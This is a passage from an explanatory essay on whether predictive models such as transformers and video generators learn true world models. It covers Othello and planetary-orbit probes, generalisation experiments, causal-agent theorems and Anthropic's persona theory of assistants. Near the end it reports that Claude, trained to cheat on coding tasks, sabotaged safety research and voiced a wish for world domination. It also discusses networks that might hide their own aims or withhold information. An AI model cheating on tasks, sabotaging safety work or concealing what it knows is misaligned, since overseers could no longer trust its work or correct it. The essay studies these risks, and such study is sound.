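5. The researchers compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

One of the simpler test systems is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position 2. A copy of the model that was never trained on a label for position 2 has no way to determine that label, but if the model has learned to represent sequences by position, the copy should predict the same label for both sequences.

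The first measure, R-IB, is the inductive bias towards respecting state:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same state).

Here m(x) is the label a copy predicts for sequence x, and the probability is an average over copies and pairs of sequences. The second, D-IB, is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state:

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different states).

Both measures are necessary because a model that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB but couldn't distinguish states. Different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a D-IB of only 0.5 by this formula. The researchers therefore rescaled both measures so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

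On the five-position line, a transformer trained to predict the next step scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, although its top predictions were almost always legal. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not strengthened the network's bias toward treating the board as the state.

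The researchers found a partial explanation in that the trained networks were especially likely to give two different boards the same label when both allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, the boards it drew often contained mistakes but still allowed the correct set of moves. This fits the earlier point that a transformer can recompute details when it needs them.

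Despite its low scores, the network had learned something useful about the board. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to determine whether a board had more black or white discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not. Predicting random labels is also an unusual task. A learner that represents the board perfectly may still give similar boards similar labels, which is often sensible but would lower its D-IB.

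### Planets, forces and five wrong laws

In the orbit experiment described earlier, Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to physics. They used a transformer with 109 million parameters and simulated solar systems with up to ten planets. The transformer's predictions had an R² of more than 0.9999, but planets move so little between observations that even a rule that repeated each planet's last position would have explained about 99.8% of the variation around the average position in each orbit. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's, so it had learned a great deal about how planets move.

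Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state, then trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. The copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer, meaning that they trained it further, to predict the force of gravity. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. For the search for formulas, a method called symbolic regression, they used a version fine-tuned to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. Newton's law is

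F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and for another, F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance at all.

As a check, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple learner that received the true state. The search found Newton's law for all five samples, so it could have found the law if the transformer's outputs had followed it. But the strange formulas describe poor predictions and don't imply that the transformer contained five separate laws.

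### Tracing the failure to design choices

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in how the transformer's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Each token started with a random embedding, a list of numbers, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The transformer had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

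It learned this imperfectly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear readout to estimate each bin's position from its embedding, the R² was about 0.86. The bins covered 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun) on either side of the sun, so this R² corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A network needs accurate positions to calculate a force that depends on distance. However, this network may have stored better positions in a form that a linear readout misses, and its accurate predictions suggest that it did.

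In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, the quality of this map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins thus required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Fewer bins gave a better map but less precise positions.

Using the coordinates directly avoids the need to learn a map, but it creates another problem. When the network generated an orbit from its own predictions, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had tried direct coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

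L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖².

Here rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, f is the network's prediction, εᵢ is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong positions, as it must when it generates an orbit. With a moderate amount of noise, direct coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of training data tested.

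These changes still did not lead the network to Newton's approach. The last change was to limit how many past positions it could use.

| Quantity read from the activations | R² with 100 past positions | R² with 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Force of gravity | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

When given 100 positions, the network fitted an ellipse. Two positions are too few to determine that ellipse, but they give the planet's location and approximate velocity, which are enough to calculate its next position from the force. Inputs of between 2 and 100 positions gave intermediate results.

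The network with the longer context also made more accurate predictions, probably because fitting a whole ellipse reduces the effect of noise. Minimising loss therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's, and only the network with the restricted context represented force precisely.

This is good evidence that the original failure depended on the design and that learning by prediction doesn't make it inevitable. It doesn't show that the new network would pass the test the old one failed. Liu and colleagues relied on linear readouts and did not alter the representation of force or repeat the inductive bias probe. Their simulations were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force on the planet depended only on its position. The readouts therefore can't show whether a network can learn how force depends on mass.

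### When the test changes the model

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) propose instead, in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, that fine-tuning destroyed knowledge the transformer already had. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear readout without changing the network. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readout's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw input. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05, and the activations contained less information about the planet's speed and distance from the sun.

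Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. This plausibly explains the poor force predictions for our own solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on systems whose stars had different masses. The readout also had an average error of about 25%. Symbolic regression on its estimates produced a formula with a term proportional to 1/r², but that term was added to other terms instead of multiplied by the masses.

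Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. In a simulation of an exploding star, the networks predicted the explosion poorly, and no linear readout of the gas's energy had a correlation much above 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned about energy during the test.

The orbit results are less contradictory than they seem, because a network can contain information about forces and still not rely on it when it learns a new task from a few examples. Readouts test for that information, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network tends to use it when learning new tasks.

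### How far the results apply to language models

The remedies that worked for orbits don't transfer easily to text. Developers can replace bins with coordinates because positions lie on a continuous scale, but most words don't. A very short context works for orbits because two positions are enough to predict one, but it would remove information that a language model needs, since the next sentence of a story may depend on something many pages earlier. As with orbits, though, the format of the data and the length of the context could determine which of several accurate descriptions a language model learns.

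Language models also differ from the orbit transformers because their training text states many laws outright. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. The models' estimates for the other times were mostly poor, although all three had almost certainly been trained on text about Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and it may have measured whether the models could identify the problem more than whether they had learned the physics.

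Readouts from language models give mixed evidence when compared with Garg's floor. Earlier researchers had read the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations. For places around the world, letter combinations in the names alone give an R² of 0.61, but the readouts did substantially better. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the readouts scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no clear evidence of a city map. Readouts of whether a statement is true did much better. One trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified about 97% of statements on Spanish–English translation, while a classifier that used only the wording was right about half the time.

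The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 found the right arrangement every time when the clues determined it completely. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 gave consistent answers for only 21% of the situations tested. Unlike the Manhattan models, it wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so some of the inconsistency could have come from mistakes in that reasoning rather than from its representation of the seats.

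## How models behave in situations absent from training

The shortest-route model had never trained on journeys with forced detours through Manhattan, whereas an impossible Othello board only rearranges familiar discs. We need to distinguish four kinds of unseen situation to say what a model should be able to handle. Suppose a model has trained on videos of balls rolling at speeds between 1 and 4, with some hitting a wall and others hitting each other.

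| Unseen situation | Example | When the model should predict well |
|---|---|---|
| New case under the same rule | A ball at a speed of 2.37, which no training video happened to show | Test cases are as likely as they were in training, and there was enough data |
| New combination of familiar parts | Two balls that collide next to a wall | The model represents the parts separately and has learned how they interact |
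| Value outside the training range | A ball at a speed of 6 | The model has learned the true rule, not another that matches it between 1 and 4 |
| Changed rule | Balls that slow down because the floor is now rough | The opening frames reveal the change, and training included enough different rules |

If a model had learned the rule behind its data, as janus's comparison with physics suggests, it would handle new combinations and extreme values as easily as new cases. Log loss alone supports only the prediction about new cases. To predict success on new combinations and extreme values, the simulator argument also needs an inductive bias that leads the model to the right rule.

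Whether an unseen situation is a new case of something the model has learned depends on how varied the training data were. For example, if the training videos showed floors of many roughnesses, the model could treat roughness as a hidden state and estimate it from a video's opening frames. It could then do the same for a floor of intermediate roughness that it had never seen.

### Two clues in an unfamiliar context

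Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and two signs each match the truth 80% of the time, with independent errors. One positive sign makes the odds of illness 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. A second positive sign multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%. If the second sign is negative, it divides the odds by 4 and they return to even. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. Each sign adds or subtracts

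λ = log [p / (1 − p)],

where p is the reliability of the sign.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested whether a transformer can apply this calculation in situations where it was not trained to do so. Their training sequences consisted of groups of three tokens. Each group came from one of three contexts, each with its own six symbols. One token gave the value of a cause, and the other two gave the values of its effects. An effect matched its cause 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the context. The tokens came in random order, so when the cause came last, a model had to infer it from both effects.

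The researchers withheld this inference in one context by leaving the cause out of the loss whenever it came last and preventing the model from attending to it later. The model still learned to infer the cause from a single effect in that context, and from both effects in the other two contexts. They trained 45 models, each with only 4,051 parameters, using 15 random starting points for each of the three choices of withheld context.

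On the withheld inferences, the models' average error, measured as the extra log loss from imperfect probabilities, was about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random baseline. The models were especially good at recognising that the missing token had to be the cause, and they gave the right odds after one effect. After two effects that agreed, they were underconfident, as if the odds of illness were somewhat below 16 to 1.

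The theory of belief states doesn't predict this success. It identifies which histories a perfect predictor has to distinguish, given the probabilities of what follows them. In the withheld context, no training example required a prediction after two effects, so a model could have given any answer there without increasing its training loss. Mohammadpour and Franke therefore looked for the explanation in the architecture and proposed that a model can generalise if it represents symbols with the same role similarly across contexts and adds up evidence by the same procedure everywhere.

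The researchers found that the models' representations of the symbols had much the same geometry in every context, with one direction for the value and others for the role. Attention then roughly averaged the two tokens. Averaging cancels opposing effects, but it makes two effects that agree no stronger than either one, so the direction that represented belief showed only which way the evidence pointed, not how strong it was. The last normalisation step, which rescales the activations to a standard size, added the strength. The activations as a whole were smaller after two effects than after one, so rescaling enlarged the belief more. In the withheld context they shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains the lack of confidence.

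The researchers also shifted the activations along the belief direction and measured how the model's predictions changed for the cause and for an effect that had not yet appeared. Bayes' rule links the two predictions. If the cause has an 80% chance of being positive and each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, the unseen effect has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance of being positive. The two predictions changed together approximately according to this rule.

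This is a new combination of familiar parts, and the conditions were favourable because the three contexts differed only in their symbols and in the reliability of the effects. The researchers also kept the version of each model that came closest, on average across the contexts, to the exact Bayesian answers on a validation set. If that average included the withheld inferences, the selection favoured models that generalised. The models could not have learned that the cause produces the effects rather than the reverse, because different causal arrangements fit the same records, as with the two lamps.

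### Balls that return to familiar speeds

An early result from video models was much less encouraging for values outside the training range. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on simulated videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. The models received the first three frames, which were enough to determine the speeds, and generated the rest.

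For new cases within the training range, the largest model in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 on the rolling ball. This was almost perfect, since measuring speed from the true videos also gave an error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427. Neither 100 times as much data nor a model 14 times as large consistently reduced it.

The models' mistakes suggest that they imitated the most similar training videos. After training on speeds of 2.5 to 4, a model shown a slower ball tended to speed it up. When the training data also included mirror images of the videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction partway through. Another model, trained only on very slow and very fast balls, shifted intermediate speeds towards one group or the other. When the researchers filled in part of the gap without increasing the number of videos, the model handled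 most of the missing speeds correctly. A value between two training examples can therefore be as hard for a model to handle as one outside the training range if the examples are far apart.

In another experiment, all the balls in training were red and all the squares were blue. When the model was then shown red squares and blue balls, it turned the squares into balls and the balls into squares in all 1,400 tests. A person would expect objects to keep their shape, but the training videos fit both that rule and the rule that red objects are balls, so they didn't determine which rule the model should follow. In similar tests of other pairs of features, the models preserved colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape.

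Models did much better on new combinations of objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight object types, such as jars, bars and balls, which allows 70 combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
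|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Even the set of six combinations contained every pair of object types, so a model that had fully learned how pairs interact could have done well with it. The number of videos grew with the number of combinations, but results for familiar combinations stayed nearly constant, which suggests that variety made the difference. With all 60 combinations, a smaller model still produced implausible videos 24% of the time.

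These models were small and trained only on a few simulated scenes, so their failures may be weak evidence about models trained on a large part of the world's video. The failures also don't prove that models trained to predict must imitate particular cases, since orbit models with different designs learned different descriptions of the same motion. Still, the survey *World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that current video generators, which are much larger, capture regularities that go along with physical behaviour, such as things falling downwards, but don't enforce physical laws.

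Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, tested four recent video models on recordings of real accidents, such as falls and cooking mistakes. They cut each recording at the moment when the accident had become unavoidable and had the models continue it. Human reviewers found that the continuation matched the real event in only 7% to 14% of the clips they could judge. The models usually continued with calm, routine activity. When the researchers added a written warning from another AI model, which had seen only the footage before the cut, the share of matches rose to 62% for Wan-2.7 and to between 9% and 19% for the other three.

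The models could therefore depict accidents that they failed to predict. In most accidents every element is familiar and only the outcome is unusual, so a strong bias toward routine outcomes may explain the failure better than a poor model of physics. Some of the models also had little footage to work from, and Cosmos3-Super used only the last fifth of a second before the cut. The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The estimate for Wan-2.7 has a 95% interval from 46% to 78%, and an automated judge recorded almost no change for the same model, from 12% to 13%, though that judge agreed poorly with the human reviewers.

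### New maps and longer routes

Route planning makes it easier to distinguish a new combination from a value outside the training range. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained small transformers on random walks through several grid maps with some streets blocked, and then on the shortest routes between places on one of the maps. Given a start and a destination, a model had to produce the whole route as a list of compass directions, without writing out its reasoning first.

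The models found a shortest route on the other maps more than 90% of the time. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes the same type of experiment, compares this to a person who has learned to find short routes in New York and can do the same with a map of Paris. The models had already learned the streets of the test maps from the random walks, so the test was whether they could find short routes there after learning that skill on different maps.

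Success fell sharply when the shortest route was longer than any in the second stage of training. Some decline was inevitable, because longer routes offer more opportunities for error. To find out how much of the decline was due to this, the researchers split each long route into two shorter ones of a familiar length and tested these separately.

| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
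|---|---|---|
| Both halves correct when tested separately | 85% | 80% |
| Whole route correct | 77% | 53% |
| Whole route correct in cases where both halves were | 81% | 59% |

When a model could solve both halves of one of the longest routes, it still failed on the whole route 41% of the time, so difficult sections were not the only problem. Text length was probably not the cause either, because the random walks in the first stage were much longer than these routes. The models had learned to plan short routes but could not reliably keep applying the same rule on longer ones.

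Adding a small number of slightly longer routes to the training data largely fixed this problem. For routes of 30 steps, adding examples of 32 or 34 steps, equal to about 1% of the training data, raised success to nearly 90%. Examples of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even when the researchers added far more of them, and examples of 80 steps made performance worse. The improvement doesn't show that the model can extrapolate, because the added examples make a 30-step route close to a new case within the range of training lengths.

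Other remedies helped less. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct route, made training more stable but never surpassed the best result of training on examples. Generating ten routes and choosing the shortest improved results at every length, but results still declined as routes grew longer.

The choice of training examples also affected performance on new maps. With the same small budget, a model that learned one route for each of many pairs of places succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that learned up to 32 alternative routes for fewer pairs. Covering many places in training also mattered more than combining the same places in many ways. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. On one category, its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many sets of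 operations as possible, but only to 74% when more of the problems shared the same operations.

General-purpose language models have also done worse as tasks get longer. In *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% of mazes on a 3-by-3 grid but only 6% on a 10-by-10 grid, although most of its individual moves remained legal. The models in that study are now old, and they had to answer in one attempt. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that most models failed its maze tasks unless prompted to reason explicitly.

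Written reasoning can help models in unfamiliar situations, but its form matters. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained models to plan routes on pictures of maps. The best version, which wrote out a systematic search, succeeded 95% of the time within the training range and 62% of the time when the start and goal were further apart than in training. According to *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, models trained on long searches that sometimes backtracked did better on unfamiliar networks of points than models trained on the most efficient calculation. Padding the reasoning with arbitrary repetition did not have this benefit.

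A learned rule can work on problems larger than those in training. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) describes a robot-control policy that was trained in simulated buildings with three to six rooms and generalised well to buildings with 18. The policy learned by imitating a planner that took uncertainty into account. The robot also receives a new observation after each action, which may prevent small errors from building up as they do when a model writes out a whole route at once.

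### What success under changed rules would imply

None of these experiments changed the rule itself. The clearest results for that case are theorems about what an agent must have learned if it copes with many changes or goals.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision from partial observations, such as a doctor who assesses a patient's risk. An intervention then changes the environment. For example, the doctor might move to a ward where every patient has received a drug that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The agent is told what the intervention was but cannot practise under the new conditions.

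Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the best decisions under every possible intervention, and every random mixture of interventions, determine a complete causal model of the variables that affect the agent's success, including those the agent never observes. Slightly worse decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall while the shortfall is small, and it may miss weak influences. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions.

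The two lamps from earlier illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent has to guess whether lamp B is on. With probability q, someone turns B off by hand, and otherwise someone turns A on by hand. If A influences B, the chance that B is on is (1 − q) × 0.8, so the agent should switch its guess from "on" to "off" when q passes 0.375. If B influences A, the chance is (1 − q) × 0.6, and the agent should switch at about 0.167. An observer can therefore tell which causal arrangement the agent's decisions reflect from the value of q at which it switches, without examining its internals.

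Richens and Everitt's result rests on demanding assumptions. The agent must do well after interventions on every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the environment. The best decision must also depend on how the environment works, since otherwise the agent could follow a fixed rule. They expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model, and they expect the result to extend to agents whose actions affect their surroundings.

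The theorem also implies that training only on records can't guarantee good decisions after every intervention if the records fit several causal arrangements, as with the lamps.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent can see the whole state of an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules, and some route from every state to every other. It has to achieve goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

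√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)]).

Suppose the true probability is one half and the agent's success rate is always within 10% of the best possible. If the agent can handle goals of up to 11 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.24. With goals of up to 101 steps, it is at most about 0.07. In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals. Its first action shows which goal its policy treats as more achievable, and many such choices narrow down the probability.

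The guarantee is weak for rare events, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability. There is no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for the next step, and the researchers prove that even perfect choices may reveal nothing about the underlying probabilities.

The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct the environment's rule from the agent's choices, which is what "contain" means in the paper's title. It doesn't show that the agent stores the rule in one place or uses it to make decisions, as a world model in the narrow sense would require. It also doesn't apply directly to a base model, which has no goals of its own, or to an agent that sees only part of its environment.

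### The argument from simplicity

Theorems about successful agents don't explain why training would produce one. The usual explanation is that learners prefer simple rules, and simple rules tend to hold beyond the data they were learned from. The essay *From SLT to AIT*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes this precise for an idealised learner.

The learner starts with every computer program of a certain length, N bits, and considers them all equally likely. If a rule needs only K bits, the remaining N − K bits can be anything, so at least 2ᴺ⁻ᴷ of the 2ᴺ programs follow the rule. A simple rule therefore starts with a share of at least 2⁻ᴷ, even though no single program has an advantage. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update these shares as data arrive, and predicts with the weighted average of all the programs. Its total log loss then satisfies

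total loss of learner ≤ total loss of true rule + K.

The bound holds for any sequence of inputs. If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to write, a learner that sees only outdoor photographs at first and only indoor ones later has a total extra loss of at most 1,000 bits over both periods.

For the rolling ball, one possible rule is that speed stays constant. Another is that speed stays constant between 1 and 4, but faster balls slow down to 4. If the exception takes 20 more bits to write, the simple rule starts with about a million times the weight. Videos of balls within that range never change this ratio, so the learner will confidently predict that a ball moving at 6 will stay at 6.

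For neural networks, the essay replaces the number of programs with the volume of possible parameter settings. A function counts as simple if a large share of the settings produce nearly the same outputs as it does on every input that might come up, including inputs absent from training. The corresponding bound is

total loss of learner ≤ total loss of function + mε + log₂(V / Vε),

where m is the number of predictions, V is the volume of all allowed settings, and Vε is the volume of those that match the function's log-probabilities to within ε.

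These bounds limit the total loss over time, so all the extra loss could come immediately after a change. They also assume that the learner keeps updating on the correct answers, whereas a deployed model usually has fixed parameters. The network in the proof also averages over all possible settings according to Bayes' rule, while ordinary training adjusts one setting step by step.

It is even less certain whether the same rules are simple for networks as for people or computer programs. The essay conjectures that a learner based on programs could predict almost as well as one based on any given network, but it considers it unlikely that networks in general could predict almost as well as programs. Its definition of a network includes families of polynomials, and a preference for simple polynomials would probably be a poor guide to the rules that short programs can express. The essay leaves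 the question open even for transformers that write out their reasoning.

The evidence that models prefer simple solutions is mixed. Mohammadpour and Franke's small transformers reused one procedure across contexts, as a preference for simplicity would suggest. However, on two-step facts that spanned different sources, models improved only gradually with more examples, even after a general procedure should have become the simpler solution. The video models could have used the very short rule that speed stays constant, but they still shifted the speeds of slow balls towards those seen in training.

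Even a learner with the right notion of simplicity can extrapolate to the wrong answer. At everyday speeds, Newton's laws and Einstein's fit ordinary measurements equally well, and Newton's are simpler. A learner that prefers Newton's laws will make good predictions about a faster car, but its predictions will be bad for a particle moving at nearly the speed of light.

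## Getting out what a predictive model has learned

A model may have learned the right rule and still not state it when asked. A base model is trained to predict the next words of a text, and those words are often mistaken or evasive. V-JEPA 2 had a similar problem. Its encoder's activations usually showed that a closed box contained a ball, but its predictions left the ball out.

### Questions that nobody has answered

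Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. For two large n-by-n tables, the number of steps grows roughly as n^ω, and before late 2026 nobody knew the smallest possible value of ω. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) describes a long-standing conjecture that a computer can multiply matrices almost as fast as it can write down their n² entries, which would make ω equal to 2. OpenAI claims that the value is 9/4.

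Suppose that a base model trained only on text from before 2026 had somehow worked this out, and someone gave it the prompt "The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly". A perfect predictor would give a high probability to "2", probably followed by a remark about the conjecture, or to a statement that the value is unknown. It would give almost no probability to the correct answer, "9/4", because people did not write that.

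For much of training, a model's answers become truer as its predictions improve. Learning that 5 + 4 is 9 makes it better at both predicting textbooks and doing sums. But once it has learned what most writers get right, more of the remaining improvement has to come from learning which mistakes people make and who makes them, so the loss can keep falling without the answers becoming any truer.

A very good predictor might be less useful here than a slightly worse one. Children who have just learned the rule for the past tense say "goed" until they learn the exception. A model that has learned that correct answers follow questions might likewise extend this pattern to questions that nobody has answered. With more training, it would learn that real texts don't follow those questions with correct answers.

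This is consistent with janus's claim that what a dataset can teach is limited by what its examples imply together. Getting those implications out is difficult because a model can represent one and still give it a very low probability of being what someone would write next.

### Prompts that claim to come from the future

Changing the prompt to look like a text from the future should not make a good predictor give the true value of ω. A user might begin with the title page of a mathematics textbook dated 2050, since a real textbook from that year would give the value. But everyone who wrote such a page in the training data was writing before 2026, usually as fiction or speculation, so the model should continue with more fiction or speculation. In terms of the earlier formula for a text with many possible authors, a prompt changes how much weight each author gets, but it can't give weight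 to an author whose weight is already zero.

If the model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, a prompt would have to supply about 20 bits of evidence to make that answer likely. A prompt that explained the main steps of the proof might do this, but anyone who could write it would already have done much of the work. A user could instead draw several million answers and check each one. That might succeed, but the 20 bits would come from the checking. Always taking the model's most likely answer helps when sources make separate mistakes, but here it would only return the conjecture.

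The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor and a question that nobody has answered. If some writers know the answer, a prompt that sounds like them can bring it out. Real models are also imperfect, so a detailed and convincing page dated 2050 may resemble nothing in their training data, and the data then don't determine how to continue it. A model that represents a document's date and reliability separately might combine "2050" with "reliable textbook" and try to give a real answer. Whether it does depends on its inductive bias, and its answer could still be wrong.

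### Fine-tuning and reading the activations

Developers can also fine-tune a model on thousands of questions followed by good answers. The model then predicts how a knowledgeable character would answer. But a knowledgeable person in 2025, asked for the exponent of matrix multiplication, would have said it was unknown. This fine-tuning changes whose words the model predicts, but it doesn't train the model to predict the truth.

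Still, fine-tuned models can sometimes state facts that no document contained. In the experiment with hidden cities, GPT-3.5 learned distances to "City 50337" and could then often name the city. Nothing in its training suggested that the name was unknown, so the city's real name was also the most natural continuation. The argument therefore applies mainly to questions left open in the training text and to subjects that most writers get wrong.

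A readout of the activations avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model would write. As described earlier, a readout trained on comparisons of numbers could also distinguish true statements about translation from false ones. A researcher might hope to apply such a readout to the statement "ω is 9/4".

But researchers need examples with known answers to train a readout. On those examples, what experts believe is nearly always true, so a readout that detects expert belief would fit them as well as one that detects truth. The two readouts would give different answers on open questions, which are the ones researchers care about. Even a perfect readout would give only a yes or no. Someone would have to think of 9/4 before asking about it, and would still have no proof.

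### The assistant as a character

The simulator account may no longer apply to the post-trained models that most people use. The assistant might still be a simulacrum, or post-training might have given the network itself aims.

*The persona selection model*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, takes the first view. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and robots. A base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if a program formats the user's request as a dialogue and has the model write the lines of a character called "the Assistant". According to the theory, post-training makes this character more specific, for instance by establishing that it is knowledgeable and helpful, but the Assistant remains a human-like character that the network simulates.

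The theory treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like:

P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character).

Training on a reply therefore strengthens every trait that would make the reply more likely. Suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest Assistant would cheat on a coding task 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. If the user asked for cheating, perhaps as an exercise, both would comply equally often. The table shows the resulting probability that the Assistant is malicious.

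| Training examples | Nobody asked for the cheating | The user asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One | 34% | 1% |
| Two | 96% | 1% |

Real training doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but Anthropic has observed both effects. When it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, Claude did not express that desire.

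Other fine-tuning results fit the same pattern. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as though it were the 19th century, for example giving the number of US states as 38. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

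The Assistant also behaves like a person in ways developers had no obvious reason to encourage. According to Anthropic, Claude once promised some of the company's employees that it would deliver their snacks itself, wearing a blazer and tie.

Anthropic's *Assistant axis* also provides evidence from inside the networks. Researchers recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 kinds of character, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. The Assistant was at one end of a direction in the activations, close to helpful professionals. The same direction existed in the base versions of the models, before any assistant training. The accompanying paper, *The Assistant Axis* (2026), concludes that the Assistant combines many existing character types, and that models can drift away from it during a conversation.

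This evidence makes it likely that post-training reuses much of what pretraining built. The amount of reuse may be smaller than it appears, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, current tools may be better at interpreting reused representations than new ones. Anthropic also explains some mistakes that few people would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as failed attempts to simulate a human-like character. That may be correct, but a theory that can account for both humanlike and non-humanlike behaviour is hard to test by behaviour alone.

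### Whether there is anything besides the character

Anthropic is confident that the theory explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but is unsure whether post-training gives the network its own goals, separate from any character's, and whether the theory will become less accurate as post-training increases.

In its longer discussion, Anthropic describes a range of views on the first point. On the "operating system" view, the network remains a neutral simulator, and every goal belongs to a character it simulates. On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, the network is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop playing it.

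An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the system still withholds information that the network contains.

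Anthropic's observations count against both extremes. Outside the dialogue format, its post-trained models usually behave like base models. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the closing lines of a data file, as if the request had been an entry in it. A hidden agent with its own aims would have little reason to do this.

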